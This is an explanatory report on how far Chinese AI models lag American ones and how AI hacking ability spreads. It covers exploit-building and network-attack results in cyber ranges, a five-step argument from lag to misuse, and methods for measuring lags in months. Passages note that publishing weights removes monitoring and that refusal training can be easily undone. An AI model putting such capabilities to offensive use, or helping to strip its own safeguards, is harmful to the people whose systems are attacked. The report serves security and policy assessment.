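# How far Chinese AI models trail American ones, and how fast AI hacking capability spreads

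## The models, the hacking skills and the argument from lag to spread

The most capable AI models come from a few American companies, and Chinese companies have followed months behind. The lag is the time between a leading model reaching some level of ability and a trailing model reaching the same level. In 2026 the lag began to matter for security as well as commercial rivalry. American models had become so good at breaking into computer systems that their makers limited who could use them for it, while most of the strongest models that anyone can download were Chinese. Together, these facts suggest that a hacking ability a few American companies control today would reach hostile states and criminals some months from now. Some parts of that inference have much stronger evidence than others.

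### Who makes the models

"Frontier" models are the most capable in existence at a given date. In practice, the term usually covers only models that have been announced, because companies keep some to themselves. Three American developers lead the frontier: Anthropic with Claude (whose lines include Opus, Sonnet and Mythos), OpenAI with GPT, and Google with Gemini.

Four Chinese developers are most often compared with the makers of American models. DeepSeek makes the V series, including V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, according to Prothom Alo's *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model*. Parameters, or weights, are the numerical values a model acquires in training, and they determine how it behaves. Moonshot AI, a Beijing startup, makes the Kimi models, including Kimi K3 (July 2026) and Kimi K3.1 Pro (October 2026). Alibaba, the e-commerce group, makes Qwen. Z.ai,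 formerly Zhipu AI, makes the GLM models. Researchers from Tsinghua University founded it in Beijing in 2019, and in January 2026 it became the first major Chinese AI developer to list its shares in Hong Kong.

Those details about Z.ai come from *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests AI models. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable downloadable model in the world at its release in June 2026, though still well behind the best American models at hacking. When CAISI evaluated an earlier Moonshot model in November 2025, it noted that a growing number of Chinese companies were developing leading downloadable models. A setback at any one of them would therefore not necessarily change the lag much.

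### Open-weight and closed models

A closed model stays on its developer's servers. Customers send requests and get answers, and the developer can monitor the traffic, block dangerous requests with automatic filters, ban a user or withdraw the model. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify.

People have good reasons to want open-weight models. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in July 2026, notes that users can run such a model without sending data to anyone, adapt it to a special task, and rely on it to stay the same whatever the provider later decides. Some safety research is possible only with access to the weights. But publishing the weights permanently removes most of the developer's means of preventing misuse. A developer can't monitor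 or ban users without controlling access to the model. Developers can train a model to decline harmful requests, but someone who has the weights can often undo that training easily, and nobody can recall copies already on private machines.

Chinese open-weight models are widely used. They made up 41 percent of a year's downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing such models, which was a larger share than any other country's. The figure comes from Hugging Face data cited in Guangming Online's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026).

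Still, not every Chinese model is open-weight. In November 2026 Alibaba launched its new flagship, Qwen4-Max, without releasing the weights, a break with earlier Qwen flagships (Stan, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, 2026). Alibaba said the model scored near the top of coding benchmarks, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro (Bloomberg, *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals*, 2026).

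### Finding a flaw, building an exploit, attacking a network

"Hacking ability" covers at least three abilities, and a model can be strong in one and weak in another.

The first is finding a flaw, which means reading or testing software until a weakness turns up. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. Anyone who could connect to a machine running OpenBSD could use the flaw to crash it.

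Finding a flaw is a different task from building an exploit, which is code or input that uses the flaw to make a system do what it should not. Many flaws never yield a useful exploit. Mythos Preview also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a program that many video services depend on, but Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, thought it would be hard to turn into a working attack. In the Linux kernel, the core of the software that runs most of the world's servers, the model found several flaws that an attacker could trigger remotely. After several thousand scans it had not exploited any of them, because the kernel has layers of defences. It did succeed with a more limited kind of exploit, combining several Linux flaws to give someone who already had an ordinary user account complete control of the machine.

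Tests on the Firefox browser give the clearest measure of how far apart these two abilities can be. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model, had found a set of flaws in the browser but turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, which produced working exploits 181 times.

A single working exploit usually gets an intruder past only one barrier. The third ability is to carry an attack through a whole network, using what is found on each machine to reach the next. AISI tests this on simulated networks called cyber ranges. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network of about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete its 32-step attack. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview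 was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

Skill at one of these does not guarantee skill at the next, and the order can even look reversed. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested the Moonshot model on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code inside the Chrome browser. The best models achieved the most serious result, running code of the attacker's choosing, on an average of 20 flaws, while Kimi K3 achieved it on none. Yet Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones once in ten attempts. The designers of that range built in a path for an attacker to follow, and following it evidently does not take the exploit-building skill that the Chrome test requires. A claim that a Chinese model has caught up at hacking is therefore hard to interpret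 without knowing which ability was tested.

### Why the question became urgent in April 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. It wanted first to develop safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs. In the meantime it gave selected defenders access under the name Project Glasswing. These were large companies such as Apple and Microsoft, and over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The model's ability to build exploits was one of the main reasons for this caution. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that the company's testers worried most about the model's ability to turn flaws into the building blocks of an attack and then join them into a complete attack.

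In the announcement, Anthropic also warned that, given the pace of AI progress, it would "not be long before such capabilities proliferate", possibly to actors with no commitment to using them safely. Anthropic had guessed that another company would need six to eighteen months to release a comparable model, but by the end of April AISI had found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could finish The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers*. This is evidence that a lead can be short, but it is weak evidence about how soon attackers will get these capabilities, because OpenAI is an American rival and it too reserved the less guarded versions for vetted defenders.

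Sceptics pointed out that Anthropic had a commercial interest in describing its own product as formidable. In *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tried to settle from public evidence whether Anthropic had exaggerated. It examined two abilities separately and reached a different verdict on each.

Epoch found a clear jump in exploit development. It combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks, most of them tests of exploit building, into a single index, on which Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025. The 90% interval is wide, from three months to thirteen. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of one to five. Those intervals overlap, but some individual results show a clear gap. Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview exploited 21 of the 41 Chrome flaws that Kimi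 K3 later failed to exploit, running arbitrary code each time, while no other model in the same set-up succeeded on any of them. According to Epoch, some people had seen no difference from GPT-5.5 because a number of early comparisons used an unfinished version of Mythos Preview, which was about as good as GPT-5.5, and others used benchmarks that were too easy to separate the two models.

The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. No benchmark was hard enough to compare the best models at it, so Epoch looked at how many serious flaws 21 notable organisations had recorded. The count exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and by 262% in May. But the model may not account for the whole increase. Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the search when the model arrived, and older models with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws.

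There is some evidence that other models would have found the same flaws. The startup AISLE claimed that even small open models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased, though recognising a flaw that somebody has already located may well be easier than finding it in a large codebase. The maintainers of curl, a widely used and heavily audited piece of software, had already run several AI scanners over it before they tried Mythos Preview. The new model found one more flaw, of low severity, and raised four false alarms. Curl is a hard test because earlier searches had left little to find, and one project cannot settle the general question. Epoch AI concluded that the model's advantage in this area probably lay in fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws were serious, and that it was unclear how much better it was at finding flaws on a fixed budget.

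If older and cheaper models already find flaws well, then that ability has already spread and there is no lag left to estimate. The newer ability that Anthropic held back in April was turning flaws into working exploits and carrying a long attack through to the end.

### The argument in five steps

AISI describes the gap between closed and open-weight models as "preparation time" for defenders, with an estimate of four to seven months for hacking. Written out in full, the reasoning that leads from a Chinese lag to attacks by hostile states and criminals goes like this:

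1. An American laboratory reaches a capability.
2. A Chinese laboratory matches it some months later.
3. The matching model becomes available to others.
4. Hostile actors can afford and operate it.
5. Operating it produces successful attacks.

Each step can fail independently. Although the American models exist, step 1 still fails for a given skill if the new model's apparent lead came from a bigger budget, as may have happened with finding flaws.

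Step 2 was still in doubt in July 2026, when AISI warned that it could not predict from its measured lag whether open-weight models would repeat the large jumps of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. By December, one open-weight model had done so on one kind of test. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares Moonshot's model with Mythos Preview's successor, released by Anthropic in June, on three new simulated networks. Moonshot had published the weights in November, so step 3 has also happened for this skill. Its predecessor's record on Chrome is a reason not to assume that Kimi K3.1 Pro also matches Mythos 5 at building exploits.

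Qwen4-Max shows how step 3 can fail while step 2 holds, because a Chinese company can build a strong model and keep its weights closed. Whether step 3 holds may also depend on who wants the model. Closed weights stop a criminal gang from downloading a model and stripping out its safeguards, but they would not stop the developer from supplying it to its own government.

For step 4, the running cost looks low. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) gives AISI's figure of about $42 per successful attack with Kimi K3.1 Pro. That figure covers only computing, and the attacks were run by specialists who had the targets ready. An attacker also needs somewhere to run a very large model. CAISI used cloud servers with advanced data-centre chips to run even the smaller GLM-5.2.

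The tests provide the least evidence about step 5. The simulated networks had no human defenders, and Martin quotes AISI's caution that the results do not necessarily show a model could break into a well-defended network. A model might pass every test so far and still fail against a company that notices the intrusion in the first hour. Many organisations would not notice, though, and the simulations may be more realistic for them.

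Even if all five steps hold, the lag covers only the second. Mythos 5 came out in June 2026. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched it four months later, in October, and its weights became available to download in November. Attackers then have to set the model up, learn to use it and pick their targets. Unless they can get access to the American model itself, they have to wait at least as long as the lag.

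## What a lag in months means and how it is calculated

Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 after four months on one kind of test. A lag in general ability is harder to measure in months, because two models almost never get the same score and often haven't taken the same tests. Whoever calculates the lag has to put the models on a common scale, decide when two scores count as equal, and choose which models and dates to compare. Some of these choices change the answer by a week or two, and others by several months.

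### The lag and the score gap

On a graph with time along the bottom and ability up the side, one rising line shows the best American model so far, and a lower line shows the best Chinese model so far. The lag is the horizontal distance between the lines at a chosen level of ability. The blog post *How far do open weights trail the frontier* measures the lag between open-weight and closed models this way. The vertical distance between the lines on a single date is the score gap.

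The lag in months can look small even when the gap in scores looks large. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, scored 51 on the index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. GPT-5.4 had reached that score 3.4 months earlier, but by June the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) gives the lag as 3.4 months but warns that this figure applies to one level of ability and is not the distance to the frontier.

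The number of months that a score gap represents depends on how fast the leader is improving. Epoch AI tracks this pace on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into one score. The best models have gained about 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before they answer) appeared. Before that, the best models gained about 6 points a year. A follower 7 points behind is therefore six months behind at the recent pace, but would have been fourteen months behind at the old one. Because the pace has risen this much, a lag can stay at six months for years while the score gap more than doubles.

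### How item response theory puts models on one scale

Raw test scores are a poor basis for either measure. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them. Each one is useful only for a while, because it can't distinguish between models so weak that they all score near zero or so strong that they all score near 100%. Models released two years apart may therefore have no useful benchmark in common.

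Schools have a similar problem comparing pupils who sat different exams. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, solves it by using the record of who answered which questions correctly to estimate each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty together.

CAISI uses the simplest version of the theory. Each model has one number for ability, each task has one number for difficulty, and the model's chance of solving the task depends only on the difference between them:

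chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

Here e is the constant, about 2.718. The formula gives an S-shaped curve called the logistic function. A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty has a 50% chance of succeeding. The chance is 73% if its ability is one unit higher, 88% if it is two units higher, and 27% if it is one unit lower.

The abilities and difficulties are unknown at the start, so a computer program adjusts their values until the formula fits the recorded successes and failures as closely as possible. If only strong models solve a task, its difficulty comes out high, and a model that solves many such tasks gets a high ability. Two models can be compared even if they attempted different tasks, as long as other models connect them. For example, if an old model took only easy tests and a new one only hard tests, results from a third model that took both can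 be used to estimate how much harder the hard tests are.

The formula uses only the differences between ability and difficulty, so adding ten to every ability and every difficulty would not change its results. Whoever builds the scale has to choose where zero lies and how large a point is.

CAISI defines its points in terms of odds, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A 50% chance is odds of 1, and a 90% chance is odds of 9. Under the formula, a given advantage in ability multiplies the odds by the same factor on every task, easy or hard. An advantage of 400 points multiplies the odds by ten, and an advantage of 200 points multiplies them by the square root of ten, or about three.

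CAISI's (2026) evaluation of DeepSeek's V4-Pro scored that model at 800 points and GPT-5.5 at 1,260. The 460-point difference means that GPT-5.5 has about 14 times the odds of solving any given task. If V4-Pro solves a task 50% of the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it 93% of the time. On a harder task that V4-Pro solves 10% of the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed 61% of the time, and on an easier one that V4-Pro solves 90% of the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed 99% of the time. The same difference in ability produces a gap of 51 percentage points on the hard task but only 9 on the easy one, so a model that nearly matches the leader on an easy benchmark may still be far behind.

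The lag also depends on which fields the scale covers and how they are weighted. For V4-Pro, CAISI gave equal weight to hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, regardless of how many benchmarks each field had. Someone who cared mostly about software could reasonably choose other weights and get a different lag. CAISI fits a separate scale for hacking alone. UK AISI and CAISI gave Kimi K3 a wider margin of error on that scale than the other models because its place came only from the test on Chrome flaws.

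### How Epoch builds its index

CAISI runs its own tests and has a result for each task. Epoch wants to cover many more models over a longer period, so it also collects scores that other people have published, and these are often just one average per benchmark. Epoch AI's *Overview* counts 41 benchmarks in the index. The ECI treats each whole benchmark somewhat as CAISI treats a single task, with one extra number, the slope:

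expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(slope × (difficulty − ability)))

The slope accounts for how much the tasks within a benchmark vary in difficulty. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same overall difficulty, 145.4 points. On WeirdML, which has a shallow slope, a model needs to gain about 35 points of ability to raise its expected score from 20% to 80%. On ARC-AGI, which has a steep slope, it needs about 13. ARC-AGI therefore separates models near its difficulty level well, but it is of little use for models far above or below that level.

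Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) built the first version of the index in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They chose the abilities, difficulties and slopes that minimized the squared errors between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty on extreme values. Epoch has since switched to a Bayesian method, which produces a range of plausible values for each model instead of a single best one. Epoch publishes the average of that range as the model's score, along with an interval that should contain the true value with 90% probability. A model gets a score only if at least four of its benchmark results are between 10% and 90%, because results outside that band carry little information.

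Finally, Epoch rescales the scores so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Because these two scores are fixed, they have no margin of error, and the interval around any other model's score describes its position relative to them.

Epoch calculates the scores without using release dates, countries or computing budgets. This matters for the lag because it makes the steady rise of the scores over time a finding rather than an assumption.

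ECI scores are meaningful only when compared with each other. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, when the index was new, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the "time horizon" measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they would take a skilled human. A gap of 10 points would then correspond to a time horizon about four times as long.

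Reducing ability to one number has drawbacks. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than their general score predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on a visual one, while some of Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) fits four separate abilities to the same kind of data, including one for scientific knowledge and one for long practical tasks. A Chinese model could be two months behind on one of these and a year behind on another, and the single score would not show the difference. Ho and colleagues also acknowledge that, because the index works with averages, splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would in effect double its weight without adding information.

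*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* goes further, arguing that, as with IQ, the claim that one 15-point step equals another depends on the assumptions behind the scale. This seems right, but it weakens score gaps more than lags, because finding when a Chinese model matched an American one requires only the order of the models and their dates. Stretching the top half of the scale would change every score gap there but not those lags.

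The order looks fairly robust. *Messier* (2026) fitted the simple one-number version of item response theory to a different collection of test results and ranked 74 models much as the ECI does, with a rank correlation of 0.84, where 1 would be an identical order. But many neighbouring models could still swap places at that correlation, and a lag often depends on which of two neighbours ranks higher.

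A bigger limitation for security purposes is that the general index includes almost no hacking benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes a separate Cyber ECI, which adds 34 hacking benchmarks. Epoch scales it to rise at the same overall pace as the general index, so it can show that one model is ahead of another at hacking, but not whether hacking ability has grown faster than general ability. The measured lag also varies between hacking tests. UK AISI found GLM-5.2 four months behind on short tasks and seven months behind on simulated networks.

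### A worked example from 2025

The scores below come from a table that Epoch AI published around the end of 2025. They are too old to show the current lag, but they make the arithmetic easy to follow.

| Model | Country | Date | ECI | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (first version) | US | 25 March 2025 | 144.0 | 141.8 to 146.1 |
| o3 | US | 16 April 2025 | 146.8 | 144.5 to 148.8 |
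| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | China | 25 July 2025 | 145.3 | 141.9 to 148.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | US | 18 November 2025 | 154.0 | 151.5 to 159.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | China | 1 December 2025 | 144.6 | 141.0 to 147.2 |

Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-Thinking reached the level of Gemini 2.5 Pro exactly four months after Google's model came out. The lag at that level is therefore four months, and it won't change unless Epoch revises the scores.

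DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December, was at about the same level. The best Chinese score had barely moved since July, so Chinese models were now at a level that American models had reached more than eight months earlier. The four-month and eight-month figures measure different things, so they do not show that the lag doubled. The first is how long Chinese models took to match one particular level, and the second is how long before 1 December American models had reached the level Chinese models were at on that date.

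That age grows by a day every day until the follower releases a better model, and then it drops. A lag quoted on the day of a major Chinese release is therefore close to the shortest possible figure. Epoch avoids this in its own estimate of the Chinese lag by averaging over every day. For each day, it takes the best Chinese score and finds how long ago the leading American model was last at or below it, so the average includes the long waits between releases.

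Dividing the score gap by the yearly rate of improvement also gives a lag in months. DeepSeek-V3.2 was 9.4 points below Gemini 3 Pro, and American models were then improving by about 15 points a year. 9.4 divided by 15 is 0.63 of a year, or seven and a half months. This fits well with the direct comparison, because seven and a half months before Gemini 3 Pro's release is the start of April 2025, within about ten days of the first Gemini 2.5 Pro's release.

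The margin of error makes the agreement less impressive. If DeepSeek-V3.2's true score was at the top of its interval, 147.2, it was 6.8 points behind Gemini 3 Pro, or about five and a half months. If it was at the bottom, 141.0, it was 13 points behind, or more than ten months. These figures treat Gemini 3 Pro's score as exact, though its interval is even wider. It would be more accurate to give the lag as somewhere between five and ten months than as seven and a half.

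The scores also change after a model's release. Epoch estimates them all together, so new results for one model can shift the others, and it has also changed its method. In the version Epoch used in September 2026, DeepSeek-V3.2 had risen to 146.5. Its closest match among the American record-holders was now OpenAI's o3, at 147.1, instead of Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, so by this measure DeepSeek-V3.2 was seven and a half months behind when it came out. Its gap to Gemini 3 Pro had shrunk to 6.6 points, or less than six months at 14 points a year.

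The two methods nearly agreed on the old scores but differ by almost two months on the new ones, because o3 scored more than a point above the trend for its date and Gemini 3 Pro about a point below. Converting at the average pace ignores these deviations. When a direct match is available, it seems safer, and the conversion is most useful as a check.

### Levels that the follower has not reached

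At the end of 2025, no Chinese model had passed o3's score, so the lag for that level could only be given as a minimum. By 1 December the lag was at least seven and a half months, and it was still growing.

Suppose someone had averaged the lags for the levels American models reached in March and April 2025. The answer would have been four months, because the average would have included Gemini 2.5 Pro's four-month lag but left out o3, which no Chinese model had yet matched. On Epoch's later scores, the first Chinese model to pass o3 was Kimi K2.5 in January 2026, more than nine months after o3's release.

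The same thing happens with any average over matched levels. A level that the leader reached six months ago can enter the average only if the follower matched it in less than six months. Slower cases are missing because the follower hasn't matched those levels yet. This biases the average towards short lags, especially for recent levels, which are usually the ones people want to know about.

One way around the problem is to date each lag by when it ended. *How far behind are open models*, a comparison of open-weight with closed models, does this for individual benchmarks. It sets thresholds on each benchmark, usually every five percentage points, and measures the time from when the first closed model crosses a threshold to when the first open-weight model does. OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 crossed the same ones on 20 January 2025.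 The paper counts this lag of 4.3 months as a measurement for January 2025. Every lag that ended in that month is complete, so the figure can fairly be compared with one for a later month.

But a lag of this kind shows how old a capability level was when the follower reached it, not how long the newest American model will stay unmatched. That requires a forecast, and the two figures can differ widely. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) looked back from Kimi K3 in July 2026 and found a lag of about five months. The same analysis projected that Chinese models would reach Mythos Preview's estimated general ability in March 2027, eleven months after Anthropic announced that model. The forecast is the figure needed to judge when others will have a new capability, but it is less certain because it assumes that Chinese models keep improving at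 their past rate.

### Matching models whose scores differ

Even when we look backward, a follower's score usually falls between the scores of two of the leader's models. Kimi K3, released on 16 July 2026, scored between two OpenAI models that came out a month apart. scaling01 calculated Kimi K3's lag in each of the usual ways.

| What Kimi K3 is compared with | Lag |
|---|---|
| The nearest American model above it, GPT-5.4 Pro (5 March 2026) | 4.4 months |
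| The nearest American model below it, GPT-5.3 Codex (5 February 2026) | 5.3 months |
| Trend lines through the best models of each country | 6.1 months |

Measuring from the nearest model above follows the definition most strictly, because GPT-5.4 Pro was the first release to reach Kimi K3's level. But it probably gives too short a lag, because American developers must have passed that level while developing GPT-5.4 Pro, before they had a model to release. Measuring from the nearest model below gives too long a lag, because GPT-5.3 Codex fell just short of that level. The two lags form a range, which is narrow here because OpenAI released two record-breaking models within a month. The range can be very wide when the leader releases rarely.

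Some analysts treat scores that are close enough as equal, which can change the measured lag by months. Epoch's estimate of the Chinese lag uses a tolerance of one point. On the September 2026 scores, this rule means that Kimi K2 Thinking matched o3 in November 2025, a lag of less than seven months. Without the tolerance, the first Chinese model to match o3 was Kimi K2.5, a lag of more than nine months. One point is well inside the margin of error for all three models, so neither figure is clearly wrong.

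Trend lines are less sensitive to such accidents. The analyst draws one line through the successive American record-holders and another through the Chinese ones, then measures the horizontal distance between them. scaling01 prefers this method because it uses the whole history and shows whether the lag is growing or shrinking. CAISI also fits straight lines, using only models that beat every earlier model from the same country. It starts with o1, OpenAI's early reasoning model, because progress before it followed a different pattern.

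A trend line smooths over real changes. If Kimi K3 was the start of faster Chinese progress, a line drawn mostly through older models would hide this for some months. If it was a lucky outlier, the direct comparison makes the lag look too short. One release isn't enough to tell which is true. It seems sensible to use the direct comparison to describe one model and the trend to compare the two countries.

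Luck can also make the leader appear to cross a threshold too early, because the first model to cross will often be one that scored a little above its true ability on that test. Benchmarks usually include more closed models than open-weight ones, so closed models have more chances to cross early by luck. *How far behind are open models* acknowledges that this could make its lag estimates too long but does not correct for it.

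### Which models and which dates

People often use "the Chinese lag" and "the open-weight lag" interchangeably. For a long time this did little harm. When Epoch published its comparison of the two countries, nearly all the leading Chinese models were open-weight and the leading American models were closed. *How far behind are open models* repeated its analysis with only Chinese open-weight models and got almost the same results for the period since July 2024, when the American company Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1. Before then, the Chinese lag was clearly longer than the open-weight lag, so models from other countries had made the open-weight lag shorter.

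The Chinese lag and the open-weight lag could separate again, this time because a strong closed Chinese model such as Qwen4-Max can shorten the Chinese lag without changing the open-weight lag. For the spread of hacking ability, the Chinese lag is relevant to what the Chinese government could obtain, and the open-weight lag to what anyone can download.

Another comparison sets public models against those that companies have not yet released. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the announcement, though scaling01 notes that it may not have been the final version. Counting from February would add six weeks to any lag behind that model. But correcting only the American dates would be misleading, because Chinese developers also have their models before the public does, and outsiders rarely know for how long. CAISI's comparison of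 V4-Pro with American models therefore used only publicly released models on both sides.

Leaving out models with restricted access also has a drawback. Epoch's September 2026 table has no general score for Mythos Preview, so a lag calculated from that table excludes the model that caused the alarm in April.

Even a public model can have several listed dates. Epoch's 2025 table gives both 25 March and 9 April for the first Gemini 2.5 Pro, and a later table gives 31 March. Using the April date shortens Qwen3-235B-Thinking's lag from four months to three and a half.

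For open-weight models, a more important choice is whether to use the date of first access or the date the weights are released, because developers may let customers use a model through their own service before publishing the weights. The gap was small for Kimi K3, which came out on 16 July 2026, with Moonshot planning to release the weights by 27 July. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, the weights did not follow until the next month. The date of first access is better for judging how far behind a developer is, but for an attacker who wants to run the model unmonitored, the lag ends only when the weights are released.

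## Estimates of how far Chinese models trail in general ability

Published estimates place the best Chinese models anywhere from level with the American ones to more than a year behind. Much of the disagreement arises because the estimates cover different years and use different tests and rules for what counts as a match. Estimates based on independent tests of the 2026 models mostly put the gap at three to eight months.

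### Epoch's averages

Epoch AI has the longest record, a day-by-day comparison of the two countries' models from 2023 to December 2025. Chinese models trailed American ones on its index throughout, by four to fourteen months and by seven on average. The fourteen-month gap is the time it took a Chinese model to pass GPT-4, from March 2023 to May 2024. The average combines that early gap with much closer competition later and includes nothing released in 2026, so it is more useful as history than as a current estimate.

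In October 2025, Epoch AI found that open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of three months since January 2023. In May 2026 it repeated the comparison for the first five months of that year and found a lag of four months, or 8 points on its index, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11 points. The leading open-weight models in this period were Chinese, so the result also serves as an estimate of the Chinese lag.

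The four-month figure depends on a lenient rule for when a model has caught up. Epoch recalculates the index many times, each time from a random resample of the benchmark scores. An open-weight model counts as having caught up with an older closed model if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations, even if it is probably still worse. When Epoch required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the average lag rose to six months. By that stricter rule, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026 with a score of 151.6, had caught up with GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) but not with Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025 (153.5).

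The score gap also suggests a longer lag. Epoch compares the 8-point gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. At the recent American pace of 14 points a year, gaining 8 points takes almost seven months. Four months is probably close to the shortest lag consistent with these data, and six or seven months seems more likely.

Epoch estimated a lag of seven months for Chinese models but only three for open-weight models over nearly the same period. Strong early open-weight models from outside China account for part of the difference, and the open-weight estimate's more lenient rule for what counts as a match probably accounts for some of the rest.

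### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields. It concluded on 1 May that V4 Pro was the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated and was about eight months behind the American frontier. V4 Pro's overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released in August 2025.

The individual scores show where the eight months come from. They are percentages of tasks solved.

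| Field | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 |
| Software | PortBench | 78 | 60 | 41 | 44 |
| Software | SWE-Bench Verified | 81 | 79 | 73 | 74 |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | 79 | 63 | no result | 46 |
| Science | FrontierScience | 79 | 72 | 74 | 74 |
| Science | GPQA-Diamond | 96 | 91 | 87 | 90 |
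| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 100 | 92 | 90 | 97 |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96 | 95 | 93 | 96 |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99 | 94 | 92 | 96 |

CTF-Archive-Diamond is a set of 285 difficult hacking puzzles. In PortBench, a model must rewrite a program in another programming language, and in SWE-Bench Verified, it must fix reported bugs in real software. CAISI keeps the PortBench tasks private. Its ARC-AGI-2 puzzles come from an unpublished ARC Prize Foundation set, although a few outside parties may have seen them.

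V4 Pro beat Claude Opus 4.6, which was about two months older, on all three mathematics benchmarks and did about as well in science, but scored 14 to 17 percentage points lower on the hacking puzzles, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. The lag comes mostly from those three benchmarks. All four models scored 90% or more in mathematics, so those benchmarks barely distinguish them. CAISI weighted each field equally, so ARC-AGI-2, the only abstract reasoning benchmark, counted for as much as all three mathematics benchmarks combined.

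CAISI had found a similar pattern before. In September 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the best American model won on almost all of them, and its lead was largest in software engineering and hacking, where it solved over 20% more tasks. Two months later CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and called it the best Chinese model at its release, though only a modest improvement on DeepSeek's V3.1. Kimi K2 Thinking outscored GPT-5 on one set of mathematics problems, 93.1% to 91.8%, but it solved 40.0% of the hacking challenges in Cybench, compared with 73.5% for GPT-5. CAISI gave no lag in months for either evaluation.

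In its July 2026 assessment, CAISI judged the overall ability of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 similar to that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released in December 2025, six months before GLM-5.2. That implies a lag of six months, though the assessment doesn't give a figure itself. The lag appears two months shorter than V4 Pro's, but the change of tests may account for some of the difference, because the July results leave out abstract reasoning, one of V4 Pro's weakest fields. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 42%, no better than V4 Pro.

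### Objections to the eight-month figure

Outsiders can't see PortBench's tasks, question the marking or run another model on it, and the same is largely true of the ARC-AGI-2 set. Readers therefore have to take on trust two of the three benchmarks on which V4 Pro did worst.

Keeping a test private is useful, though, because developers can't train for it as directly. Once a benchmark is public, its questions and answers circulate online and can end up in a model's training data. A developer can also train on very similar tasks and choose the version of the model that scores best. Either way, the score rises more than the ability to handle unfamiliar tasks. Epoch AI, which relies mostly on public benchmarks, cites evidence that open-weight models tend to do worse on private ones than closed models do. It warns in its *Epoch Capabilities Index* documentation that the index could understate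 the gap for this reason.

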